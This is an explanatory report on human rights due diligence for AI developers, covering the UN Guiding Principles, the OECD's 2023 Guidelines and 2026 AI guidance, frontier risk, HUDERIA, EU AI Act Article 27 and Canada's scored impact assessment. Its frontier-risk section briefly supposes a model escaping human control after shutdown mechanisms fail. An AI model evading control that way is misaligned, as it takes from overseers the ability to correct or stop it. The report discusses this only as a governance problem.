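# Human rights due diligence and impact assessment for AI developers

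## Human rights due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines

Human rights due diligence is the continuing process by which a company identifies how its business harms or might harm people's rights, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and reports on it. The process comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which apply to companies of every size and sector, and its outline is the same for an AI developer as for a mine or a clothing brand. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, recommends much the same process in its *Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct*, which it last revised with technology in mind (OECD, 2023). Some governments have since made parts of the process compulsory, as the EU did for very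 large companies in its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024.

### Where the framework came from

In 2005 the UN Secretary-General appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard scholar of international affairs, as special representative on business and human rights. An earlier attempt had just failed: a UN expert body had drafted a set of Norms in 2003 that would have placed human rights duties directly on companies, and governments declined to adopt them. Ruggie spent six years on research, consultations and pilot projects. The framework that came out of this work in 2008 has three parts, usually known as pillars:

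- States must protect people against abuse by others, companies included.
- Companies must respect human rights, which means not infringing them and dealing with any harm in which they are involved.
- People who suffer harm must be able to get a remedy, in court or by other means.

The 31 Guiding Principles turn those pillars into practical recommendations. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. According to Ruggie and Sherman (2017), in *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles on Business*, neither the Council nor its predecessor had ever before endorsed a standard that governments had not negotiated themselves. (John Sherman was Ruggie's senior legal adviser.)

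The Principles are soft law, meaning that governments have endorsed them but they are not legally binding. A company's responsibility under them is based on what society expects, and in some respects goes further than the law. A company should respect all internationally recognised rights, at a minimum those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two main UN covenants and the International Labour Organization's core labour standards, even where the local government does not enforce them. Where local law makes full respect impossible, the company should respect these rights as far as it can and be able to show that it tried.

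Soft law can still gain force indirectly, for instance when lenders make due diligence a condition of project finance. It also leads to more soft law. The UN Guiding Principles are short and leave much open, and Partiti argues in *Polycentricity and Polyphony in International Law* that this openness led to the later instruments that tell companies how to organise due diligence.

### What the company has to do

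Ruggie borrowed the term "due diligence" from business, where the buyer of a company examines its contracts, debts, pending lawsuits and polluted land to decide whether to buy and at what price. That process assesses risks to the buyer, while human rights due diligence assesses risks to other people. A clothing brand that vets a new supplier in the ordinary way checks whether the factory is solvent and will deliver on time, and perhaps whether a scandal there could hurt sales. Under the Guiding Principles, the brand also has to find out whether the workers are safe and free to leave, even if any abuse would never become public. The brand may use one risk-management system for both inquiries, provided that it covers harm to people as well as harm to the brand.

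Under Principle 17, due diligence should start early, since a badly drafted contract can build in a harm, and continue for as long as the activity does. It should be more elaborate for large companies and for those whose business could do severe harm. A company with thousands of suppliers need not examine them all and can begin with the countries, products or types of client where the danger is greatest.

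The company then assesses its adverse impacts (Principle 18). An adverse impact is actual or possible harm that removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy a human right. The company has to learn what its own activity would do to identifiable people in the place where it operates, so a general list of the industry's dangers is not enough. It examines the state of human rights there, works out who could be affected, lists the rights at stake and projects how its plans could damage them. A study of this kind is called a human rights impact assessment, and it is only one step in due diligence. The company should consult the affected people directly, in a language they speak, and turn to independent experts or human rights defenders only where direct consultation is impossible. It should repeat the assessment periodically, as well as before major decisions such as a product launch and when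 conditions around it change.

Principle 19 deals with integrating the findings and acting on them, which depends largely on who in the company has the authority and budget to act. The brand's auditors may discover that tight delivery dates are driving forced overtime at a supplier, but only the purchasing department can change those dates. If the finding never reaches that department, or if its buyers earn bonuses for speed, the assessment won't reduce the overtime.

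The company should next track whether its response is working (Principle 20), using both numbers and qualitative evidence, including what affected people themselves report. Under Principle 21, it should then communicate what it has done in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate. Companies whose operations carry a risk of severe harm should publish formal reports. Companies may withhold information that would endanger people or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality, which leaves a fair amount of room for those that want to disclose little.

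The UN Guiding Principles treat remedy as separate from due diligence. Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. The remedy can be an apology, restoration of what people lost, rehabilitation, compensation or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. Companies should also run or join a complaints channel that affected people can use directly, but they should not use it to stop anyone from going to court.

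No company can deal with everything at once, and Principle 24 settles the order: the most severe harms come first, along with those that delay would make impossible to undo. Severity has three components:

- **Scale** is how grave the harm is.
- **Scope** is how many people it reaches.
- **Reversibility** is how far anyone can put it right.

Suppose the brand learns that twenty of its suppliers pay wages a week late and that one keeps its fire exits locked. The late wages affect far more people, but the brand addresses the locked exits first because employers can compensate workers for late pay, while deaths in a fire can't be remedied. Cost to the brand does not affect the ranking. A company ranks its harms against one another rather than against a fixed threshold.

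### Cause, contribute and directly linked

A company's responsibilities depend on how it is involved in a harm. The United Nations distinguishes three kinds of involvement, illustrated here with invented examples from the clothing trade.

| Involvement | Example | Expected action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company causes the harm | The brand pays women in its own shops less than men for the same work | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it or cooperate in it |
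| The company contributes to the harm | The brand doubles an order a week before the deadline, and the supplier forces its staff to work through the night | Stop contributing, and use leverage to reduce whatever harm remains | Provide it or cooperate in it |
| The harm is directly linked to the company's operations, products or services | A supplier breaks its contract and secretly sends embroidery to a workshop that employs children | Use leverage over the supplier to prevent or reduce the harm | Not required, though the brand may take part |

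The distinction between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it matters most, because companies are not expected to provide remedy for harms to which they are only linked. The Guiding Principles do not specify how large a part a company must play before it has contributed. The OECD requires the contribution to be substantial, meaning that the company's conduct causes or facilitates another party's harm, or gives that party an incentive to cause it. Trivial contributions do not count. A company's involvement can also change over time. A brand that learns of the child labour and continues to place the same orders at the same prices will find it increasingly hard to argue that it is only linked to the harm.

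Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of the party doing the harm. A company that has leverage should use it, and one that has too little should try to get more, for example by training the supplier, offering better terms for better conduct or joining forces with other buyers. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how its departure would affect the people concerned, since a factory that loses its main customer may dismiss the workers the company meant to protect. A company that cannot do without the supplier may stay, but the more severe the abuse, the sooner it needs to see change. While it stays, it must be able to show its efforts and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

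### Does a careful company still answer for the harm?

"Due diligence" has a legal meaning much older than its business one. It is a standard of conduct, which a person meets by taking reasonable care, even if harm follows. Roman law held people liable for accidental harm if they had failed to behave as a prudent head of household would, and the modern law of negligence descends in part from that test.

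Bonnitcha and McCorquodale argue in *The Concept of 'Due Diligence' in the UN Guiding Principles on Business*, the 2017 article to which Ruggie and Sherman were replying, that the Guiding Principles use "due diligence" to mean both a standard of conduct and a management process without explaining how the two relate. Suppose the brand owns a factory and inspects it every month, but a boiler with no known defect explodes. If due diligence is the standard for judging the brand's conduct, the brand met it and owes the injured workers nothing under the Principles. If it is only a management process, the brand still owes them a remedy because it caused the harm.

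Bonnitcha and McCorquodale resolve the ambiguity by separating harm a company does itself from harm done by third parties. In their view, a company is responsible for its own harm regardless of fault, but it meets its responsibility for third-party harm if it takes reasonable steps to prevent and reduce it. They point to Principle 13, under which a company should "avoid" causing or contributing to harm but need only "seek to prevent" harm to which it is merely linked. They also draw a parallel with international human rights law, where a state can use its diligence as a defence for abuses by private persons but not for its own violations. They add that the company holds the records of how careful it was, so it would have been wrong, after the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, to make the victims prove that the safety systems had been badly maintained.

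Ruggie and Sherman reject both their critics' analysis and their proposed rule. They argue that the corporate responsibility is a social norm that does not derive from Roman law or the duties of states, and that the Principles define due diligence for their own purposes. In their view, whether a company must provide remedy depends on its involvement in the harm, not on the quality of its due diligence process. They object that under their critics' rule, a company that had done its due diligence but failed to foresee a harm would not have to provide any remedy.

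That is wrong as a general charge, because Bonnitcha and McCorquodale hold the opposite about harm a company does itself. In *A rejoinder to John Gerard Ruggie & John F. Sherman, III* (2017), they objected that the reply had mischaracterised their central argument. The two sides therefore agree about the boiler, and the official commentary to Principle 22 supports them: even a company with the best policies may cause harm it did not foresee, and it must then take an active part in the remedy. Their remaining dispute is mainly about harm that a company and another party produce together, like the forced night shift in the table. Ruggie and Sherman hold that the brand contributed to that harm and owes its part of the remedy, however good its process was. Dividing harm into "own" and "third-party" makes that case harder to place, although Principle 13 treats contributing to harm as the company's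 own conduct.

The critics also worry that in practice companies will carry out the process and forget the responsibility behind it. They cite a 2012 oil and gas industry guide that treats due diligence as good practice and omits remedy, along with an analysis of statements by thirty large companies. Ruggie and Sherman reply, based on their own advisory work, that companies find due diligence difficult in long supply chains but are not confused about what it means. Neither side offers much measurement to support its claims.

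Legislatures have handled legal liability in different ways. The US Securities Act of 1933 gives directors a defence against claims over false statements in a share offering if they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statements were true. The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires large companies to publish a yearly statement on slavery in their supply chains, but does not make them liable for the slavery itself. The commentary to the Guiding Principles says that due diligence should help a company show that it took every reasonable step, but that the company should not assume this alone will clear it of liability.

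### The OECD Guidelines

The OECD Guidelines date from 1976 and cover more than human rights, with chapters on labour, the environment, bribery, consumer protection and tax among others. Their human rights chapter follows the UN Principles. By June 2023, 51 governments had adhered to them: all the OECD's members, the United States included, and thirteen others, but neither China nor India. The OECD divides due diligence into six measures:

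1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce it.
4. Track the results.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or cooperate in one, where appropriate.

The middle four steps of the OECD process correspond to UN Principles 18 to 21. Its first and last steps are the policy commitment and remedy, which the UN text places alongside due diligence. The two also differ on how companies should set priorities. The OECD has them consider severity and likelihood together, whereas Principle 24 refers to severity and the danger of delay. A severe but unlikely harm can therefore rank higher under the UN text.

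The 2023 revision of the OECD Guidelines brought technology fully within their scope. Companies should now carry out due diligence on the development, financing, sale, licensing, trade and use of technology, including the collection and use of data. They should consider both a product's intended uses and its foreseeable misuse. Under the revised text, a seller's business relationships include businesses that buy, license or use its product. Individual consumers are generally not included, but a company can still contribute to harm they cause. The OECD also recognises that after a sale, the seller may no longer see how the product is used and may lose most of its leverage, so precautions before the sale matter more. The OECD applied these expectations to AI in separate guidance in 2026.

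Companies follow the Guidelines voluntarily, but the campaign network OECD Watch stresses on its *OECD Guidelines* page that each adhering state has bound itself to set up a National Contact Point. This office promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints that a company has departed from them. Trade unions, campaign groups and affected communities can all bring a case. The Contact Point can offer mediation and publish a statement on the outcome, but it cannot impose a fine or order compensation, and a company can refuse to take part. The 2023 revision changed the procedures in ways meant to make the Contact Points more visible and effective. In *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines sets Stronger Standards for Companies*, Marian Ingrams of the Dutch research centre SOMO welcomed most of the new text on corporate conduct but judged the expectations placed on governments weak.

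## Carrying out due diligence at an AI developer, and whether it fits frontier risk

A clothing brand's worst human rights problems usually lie with its suppliers. An AI developer has suppliers too, including firms that hire people to label its training data, but much of the harm it may be involved in happens after a sale, when customers use its model in ways it did not choose. *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) adapts the OECD's six-step process to this situation. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance, which is voluntary, like the Guidelines it builds on.

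The guidance divides companies into three groups by what they do:

- Group 1 supplies inputs, such as labelled data, code, cloud computing, chips and investment.
- Group 2 designs, builds, tests, releases or operates AI systems.
- Group 3 uses AI systems in some other business, as a bank or a manufacturer might.

The groups overlap, so a developer that runs its own data centres and screens job applicants with its own model belongs to all three. Most of the practical examples are for Group 2. The text excludes mining and hardware manufacturing because the OECD covers them in separate guidance. The OECD's use of "deploy" can mislead readers of EU law. It means making a system available, whereas the "deployer" in the EU AI Act is closer to a Group 3 user.

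### The six steps at a developer

A hypothetical developer sells 4,000 businesses access to a general-purpose language model, partly through resellers. Its due diligence starts with policy and management. The board takes overall responsibility for AI conduct, and senior managers oversee the due diligence. Staff whose decisions affect risk, such as those who gather data or design the system, get defined duties, and the company can include this work in their performance reviews. The company also sets risk-tolerance thresholds, which it uses to sort risks into low, medium and high and to decide which need closer study.

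To identify harm, the developer keeps a register of its systems and fills in a short questionnaire for each new one. A worrying answer leads to a full assessment. The developer considers who will use the system and where, what data and labour went into it, and what misuse is reasonably foreseeable. Some dangers arise before release, such as theft of the model or misuse inside the company. Others appear only when two systems that are harmless on their own start to interact.

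A developer with 4,000 customers cannot investigate them all equally, so the OECD lets it start where the risk is greatest, as a brand may with its suppliers. The developer might automatically approve a bakery's ordering assistant, but flag a sale to a police force that tracks dissidents and hold it until someone has reviewed it. The OECD suggests combining these flags with the checks companies already run for export controls and sanctions, and extending them to resellers through contracts and training.

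The OECD wants consultation to be two-way and to take place before major decisions, but accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems may not manage this at several stages for each one. Consultation on a specific product may be practical only in certain high-risk contexts. For other products, the company can consult on broader subjects and apply the lessons. This is realistic, but the developer may never consult the people affected by a product that it has itself ranked as low-risk.

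Prevention covers the whole life of the model. The developer reviews its training data, attacks its own system to find weaknesses (known as red teaming) and protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft. It can release the model in stages as evidence about the risks comes in, limit how many outputs a customer may generate, filter unsafe requests and turn some customers away. As long as the developer runs the model on its own servers, it keeps leverage over customers after the sale because it can withhold updates, support or the service itself. Ending a business relationship is a last resort, and may not be possible for a company that depends on one of the few makers of advanced chips or general-purpose models.

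The developer then tracks whether its measures work, using incident records, audits and the experience of affected communities. It should publish the significant risks it found, how it ranked them, what its tests showed and how people have tried to get around its safeguards. An endnote weakens this considerably by letting companies withhold information that may endanger their competitive position, unless investors need it to make informed decisions and avoid being misled. It makes no similar exception for people the product has harmed.

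The developer owes a remedy for harm it has caused or contributed to, and it may have to shut the system down to guarantee that the harm will not recur. If another company caused the harm and the developer is only linked to that harm, the developer should press the company to provide the remedy.

The OECD draws on a 2021 paper from the B-Tech Project, the UN human rights office's project to apply the Guiding Principles to technology companies, for its options on remedy. It refers developers to a 2022 brief on sales partners by BSR, a non-profit consultancy on responsible business, for controls on who gets access to a model. BSR assessed the generative AI value chain in February 2025, and the UN office reported on technology companies the same year. B-Tech and BSR launched work on product design in July 2026.

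### Companies V, X and Y

The OECD uses three fictional companies to illustrate causing a harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it.

Company V builds and runs a generative model. It trains the model partly on private data that users supply when they subscribe or type in prompts, does not properly inform them, and fails to stop the model from revealing the data in its outputs. Company V causes the harm to privacy because its own conduct is enough to produce it.

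Company X sells a system that monitors workers through cameras, emails and internal messages, and flags behaviour such as frequent negative remarks about the employer. One buyer, Company A, has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting. It uses the system in a warehouse and dismisses people it believes are organising a union. Company X contributes to that harm because it designed a product whose intended use was likely to hurt people, without sufficient safeguards, and sold it to a customer whose record made abuse more likely.

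The OECD then considers a different customer, a university that obtains the same system for a productivity study and also secretly uses it on its own employees. This time Company X has not substantially facilitated the harm, because the use the university reported was unlikely to cause any and the university's record contained no warning signs. Company X would presumably be only directly linked to the harm, though the OECD does not name the category.

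The software is identical in both cases and lacks the same safeguards, so the different result comes from the buyer's stated purpose and record. A seller could conclude that it is safe as long as its customers state a plausible purpose on the form. The problem is greater for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use to judge, so even more depends on what the developer knew about the customer.

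Company Y is developing a system to detect a skin cancer and buys labelled images from Company B. Many of B's workers say that labelling graphic images has damaged their mental health, and B offers them no support. Y is directly linked to the harm through its purchases. It should use its leverage over B, but it does not owe the workers a remedy itself. If Y keeps buying and does nothing, it may over time come to contribute to the harm.

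### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, alter it and run it on their own machines. These developers belong to Group 2, since the OECD includes companies that release a system by any channel and mentions the distribution of open-source software. They should therefore carry out all six steps, but most of what the OECD recommends after a sale does not work for them, because a person who has downloaded the weights doesn't need the developer's servers, updates or support. The developer can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, but the OECD concedes that such a licence may be difficult to enforce for fully downloadable systems.

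Suppose a criminal group downloads an open voice model, removes its safeguards and uses it to impersonate people's relatives and ask for money. If the developer is only linked to the fraud, it should use whatever leverage it has, which is almost none, and it owes the victims nothing. If it contributed, it owes them part of the remedy. The OECD does not work through such a case, but the reasoning about Company X suggests that the answer depends on whether the developer substantially facilitated the fraud by releasing a model with weak safeguards when it could foresee the misuse. The OECD's examples of foreseeable harm include cases where there are numerous reports of bad actors misusing systems with similar functions. A developer that publishes a voice model after a wave of such fraud would therefore find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the misuse.

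A developer that publishes its model's weights therefore has to do nearly all its due diligence before release. A company that hosts its model can start with a modest safeguard and tighten it after seeing how customers behave, but one that publishes weights has to get the safeguard right beforehand, or give access in stages and publish the weights last. After release, the developer can still hold back the next version, warn the public, or ask websites and cloud providers to stop hosting an altered copy, but it can't recover the copies people already have. Cloud providers are in Group 1 and have to do their own due diligence.

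### The missing list of harms

The guidance contains no systematic account of the harms AI causes. The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and says this lets the text "remain evergreen" as understanding of the risks develops. OECD Watch, which had lobbied for two years for a stronger text, considers this a serious gap. It also criticises the OECD for not addressing governments that use AI for repression, but credits it with applying all six steps to AI and stressing consultation with affected people.

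The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents unions at the OECD, was harsher. It called the guidance "little more than a collection of broadly available information" in *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. Unions had wanted specific recommendations that they could compare with what companies do.

Part of this criticism goes too far. TUAC objects that the OECD does not acknowledge the use of AI against freedom of association, but the Company X example is about that, and the Company Y example is about harm to data workers. The OECD also lists high-risk uses, including hiring, sentencing and border control. The critics are right, though, that a handful of examples doesn't tell a developer which harms to check for or what an adequate response to each would be. The OECD's reason for leaving this out is not very strong, since it could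 have put a list in an annex and revised it. In a blog post on the day of publication, the OECD named several such harms, including low pay for data labellers, data centres' demand for water and energy, privacy breaches and deepfakes. It also promised an online tool with new frameworks and use cases later in 2026.

Linis-Dinco makes a more basic objection in *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, written for a foundation that works across Southeast Asia. Human rights violations should not be classified as risks at all, Linis-Dinco argues, because companies manage risks and sometimes accept them. The OECD does define risk as the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society, not to the company. Linis-Dinco's complaint about wording is harder to answer, because the OECD asks a company that cannot respect human rights in a country only to "consider"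 staying out or withdrawing.

### Frontier risk

Frontier AI risk is the risk that the most capable models cause very large harm, for example by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping human control. OECD Watch, TUAC and Linis-Dinco do not address it in their criticisms. The arguments below on both sides are inferences from the wording of the guidance.

Several parts of the process suit frontier risks well. Mass death ranks at the top on all three components of severity. The OECD's list of high-risk uses begins with those that pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, including the use of AI to lower the barriers to making a weapon. A developer that is not confident it can safely train a model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one. If significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already happening, the developer should stop development and deployment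 until it can sufficiently manage the risks. A model that has been shown to do harm should have to meet a high bar before the developer brings it back, and some models may have to be retired permanently.

Loss of human control fits less well into due diligence. It is not on the list of high-risk uses and would be hard to include, because it is not something customers use the model for. The OECD recommends mechanisms for shutting down a system that departs from its intended use, but these would help only if they still worked after humans had lost control.

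Ranking risks is also difficult because the OECD has companies weigh severity together with likelihood, and nobody has a reliable figure for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. In an invented example, a developer expects its model to leak the private data of 50,000 people a year, and fears that the model could help someone cause a pandemic that kills a million. To compare the two, the developer counts one death as equal to leaking 1,000 people's data, and multiplies harm by probability.

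| Assumed chance of the pandemic in a year | Expected harm, counted in leaks | Compared with the 50,000 actual leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 times as large |
| 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | One-fiftieth as large |

The order of priorities depends entirely on a probability the developer has no good way to estimate. The exchange rate between deaths and leaks is just as arbitrary, and many human rights lawyers would refuse to set one. The OECD prescribes no such formula. It expects a developer facing both a rare, very severe risk and a common, milder one to show that it is monitoring both and can respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time, which leaves the decision to the company. UN Principle 24 ranks risks by severity and by the danger of delay, so the pandemic would come first at any of these probabilities. But if the developer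 lacks the resources to work on both, it may never finish dealing with the pandemic risk, and the leaks would continue.

It is also harder to decide whom to consult. The OECD tells companies to prioritize the people most likely to be affected and those most vulnerable. A warehouse operator can identify its workers, but an engineered pandemic could harm almost anyone. The developer can consult independent experts and civil society groups instead, as the OECD allows when direct consultation is impossible. Biosecurity specialists would probably identify more of the danger than a public meeting would, but they have no mandate to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf. The developer may also have to keep the most relevant test results secret because they could help an attacker.

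Remedy may also be impossible. No company could compensate the families of a million victims, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no working court or complaints channel. This is a problem for the sixth step more than for the whole process. Due diligence gives higher priority to harms that can't be undone, so the lack of a remedy strengthens the case for prevention.

A more damaging weakness is that the process has no clear stopping point. The OECD describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement", and does not expect companies to resolve every risk at once. This makes sense for a problem like late wages at a supplier, which can be reduced each year, but much less sense for a harm that can happen only once. A developer could improve its safeguards with every model and still fall further behind if the models' capabilities grew faster.

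The risk-tolerance thresholds in the first step partly answer this objection, as does the instruction to cease development when serious harm is imminent. But the company sets the thresholds itself, and their stated purpose is to guide responses and trigger deeper due diligence, not to fix a level of danger at which work must end. The instruction to cease development would take effect late for a model that could enable an attack months after release, with no warning in between. The OECD also does not define when a risk is "sufficiently managed".

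Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks that instead use capability thresholds. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, tests its models for it and ties stronger safeguards to the result. The company doesn't have to estimate how likely an attack is, and the tests can give a warning before anyone is hurt. But the company chooses the abilities, judges the tests and can rewrite the framework. Capability thresholds are also of little use against Company V's leaks or Company X's surveillance, because neither needs an especially capable model.

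A developer can combine due diligence with capability thresholds. It could write a threshold into the policy it adopts in the first step, state what it will stop doing if a model crosses that threshold, and track and publish the results as the later steps require. The OECD's text allows this but does not recommend it.

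## Impact assessment methods: HUDERIA, the EU AI Act and public-sector scoring

Both the UN and the OECD expect a company to assess its impacts on people's rights, but neither prescribes how. Three public bodies have developed their own assessments for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, offers a voluntary method called HUDERIA. The EU AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to score its own systems.

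An example helps to compare these methods. A regional employment agency uses a machine-learning system to filter and rank the people who apply for short-term public-sector contracts, about 10,000 a year. The example comes from the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), and the details added below are invented.

### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. It places its obligations on states. Under Article 16, each state that joins must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must reflect how severe and probable the harm is, consider the views of affected people where appropriate, and continue throughout the system's life. The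 state must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

The treaty covers public authorities and companies that act for them, so it would cover a contractor that ran the employment agency's screening. As a compromise, states must address the risks that other companies create, but may either apply the treaty's obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose other measures in May 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

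In mid-2026 the treaty was still some way from entering into force. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and all the G7 countries had signed. But only the EU had ratified it, a month earlier. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state.

### HUDERIA

HUDERIA is separate from the treaty and has no legal force. A state that joins the Convention can use it, adapt it or do something else, as long as it meets its treaty obligations. Companies can use it too. The method developed from a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It has four elements.

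**Context-based risk analysis** comes first and has four steps. In the scoping step, the employment agency records the system's purpose, its training data, how far staff can intervene and who might be affected. The agency then looks for risk factors, conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. These may be in the setting, such as a history of discrimination in the sector's hiring, in the design, such as unrepresentative training data, or in the way the agency will use the system, such as poor staff training. In the mapping step, the agency lists the possible harms and considers how severe and how likely each one is for each affected group. Triage then determines how much further work the system needs, which may be none if the risk is low.

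At triage the agency also answers the "zero questions", which concern whether to build or use the system at all:

- Is AI appropriate for the problem, or would existing tools and processes do better?
- Will the system meet the agency's needs?
- Will its effects be equitable across the groups affected?
- Are the data good enough?
- Does the agency have the people and money to manage the risks?
- How might someone misuse the system?

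The agency might find that a simple check for required licences and qualifications removes most unsuitable applications, leaving little for a riskier ranking model to add. These questions are useful to ask before the budget is spent, but their stated purpose is to determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks. That is an awkward test for human rights, because the agency benefits from faster processing while applicants are harmed by discrimination. HUDERIA partly deals with this by also having the agency consider whether the use is incompatible with respect for human rights, whatever the benefits.

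**Stakeholder engagement** is the second element. The agency identifies the affected groups, considers what its own team may miss, sets aims for the consultation, chooses a method and carries it out. A team whose members have never had a long illness may not notice that the system marks people down for gaps in employment. But the Council of Europe lets the agency decide whether to consult anyone, a weaker standard than UN Principle 18, which expects direct consultation.

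The third element is the **risk and impact assessment** itself. The agency returns to the harms it has mapped, works out how each could happen and looks for others. One prompt concerns systems that operate alongside others with a similar function. If most employers in the region rank applicants with the same software, a person it ranks too low may be turned down everywhere, which is much more serious than losing one contract.

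The last element is a **mitigation plan**. The options, in order of preference, are to avoid a harm, reduce it, restore the position of the people affected, or compensate them. The agency could remove employment gaps from the data, have a person read a sample of the rejected applications, reopen cases the system got wrong and, where nothing else works, pay compensation. It should then review the whole assessment whenever the system, its users or the job market changes.

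HUDERIA does not specify how to combine severity and probability. The agency may use numbers, a matrix or written rules, and the choice can determine which harm it addresses first. Suppose the agency rates two harms from 1 (low) to 4 (high), where a high reversibility rating means the harm is hard to undo.

| | People with past illness lose contracts | Applicants get no useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
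| Scale | 4 | 1 |
| Scope | 1 | 4 |
| Reversibility | 3 | 1 |
| Probability | 2 | 4 |
| All four ratings multiplied | 24 | 16 |
| Severity ratings added, then multiplied by probability | 16 | 24 |

Both formulas look reasonable, but they give opposite answers. An agency that chooses its formula after seeing the ratings can choose the one that gives the priorities it wants. It should therefore choose the formula beforehand and publish it, though HUDERIA does not require either.

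The April 2026 edition of HUDERIA still lacked much of its supporting material. The Council of Europe's ministers had approved the methodology in February 2025 and a first set of resources a year later. These resources, labelled A, B, C, E and F, are three lists of risk factors, a list of areas of concern and a list of sectors. All five support the methodology's first element. The drafting committee considered a Resource D but left it out. Guidance on stakeholder engagement and on who is responsible for what was due later in 2026.

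### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

HUDERIA is optional for the employment agency, but an agency in the EU will have to comply with Article 27 of the AI Act, because the Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

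The assessment has six parts, set out in the text that the compliance site RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces. The agency would describe:

1. how the ranking fits into its recruitment process;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the developer has disclosed;
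5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if the harm occurs, including how applicants can complain.

The list does not include alternatives to the system or a ranking of harms by severity. The sixth part deals with what happens after a risk has materialised, which is late for an applicant who has already lost the job. Article 27 also does not oblige the agency to consult anyone. *Unlocking Ethical AI*, by the law firm Timelex, notes that the Act only encourages public-sector deployers to involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society. Deployers that want a fuller process can follow the five phases in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the civil society group ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, mainly for public authorities.

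The agency must send its completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but does not need the regulator's approval to start using the system. As a public authority, it must also register its use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the findings. An equality body that needs the full assessment for its work can get it through the regulator.

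In similar cases, the agency may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the developer. This saves work, but a developer's assessment cannot describe the agency's applicants or how its staff use the ranking. A developer with hundreds of public customers could write much of the assessment each one submits.

The EU amended Article 27 in July 2026 through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also changes how the rights assessment overlaps with the data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. The earlier wording, preserved in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, required the rights assessment to "complement" the data protection one. A deployer can now refer to relevant sections of its data protection assessment or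 copy them in. The agency would avoid some duplication but still has to cover harms that have little to do with data, such as the loss of a fair chance at a job.

If the agency introduces its system before December 2027 and the design does not change significantly, it has longer to comply, until 2 August 2030.

The official template is still a draft. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, published it on 16 November 2026, after preparation with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool.

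### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment leaves less room for judgement. Federal departments must complete it before using a system that makes administrative decisions about people or helps officials make them. Each answer carries points. Questions about the project, the algorithm, the data and the decision's effects produce a raw impact score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. Questions about consultation, data quality, fair procedure and privacy produce a separate mitigation score.

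Under the rules as they stood in 2025, a department that earned at least 80% of the available mitigation points could take 15% off its raw score. The result placed the system at one of four levels:

| Final score | Impact level |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | I |
| 26–50% | II |
| 51–75% | III |
| 76–100% | IV |

Suppose a federal department ran the CV-screening system and the system's raw score was 54%, which is Level III. The system would stay at Level III with 79% of the mitigation points, but with 80% its score would fall to 45.9% (54 × 0.85), which is Level II. Deducting 15 percentage points instead would give 39%, also Level II.

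The level determines the safeguards. At Level III, a person had to make the final decision, and the department's most senior official had to approve the system. At Level II, the system could decide without direct human involvement. The department could therefore drop to Level II, and lose the requirement for a human decision, by earning one more percentage point of mitigation.

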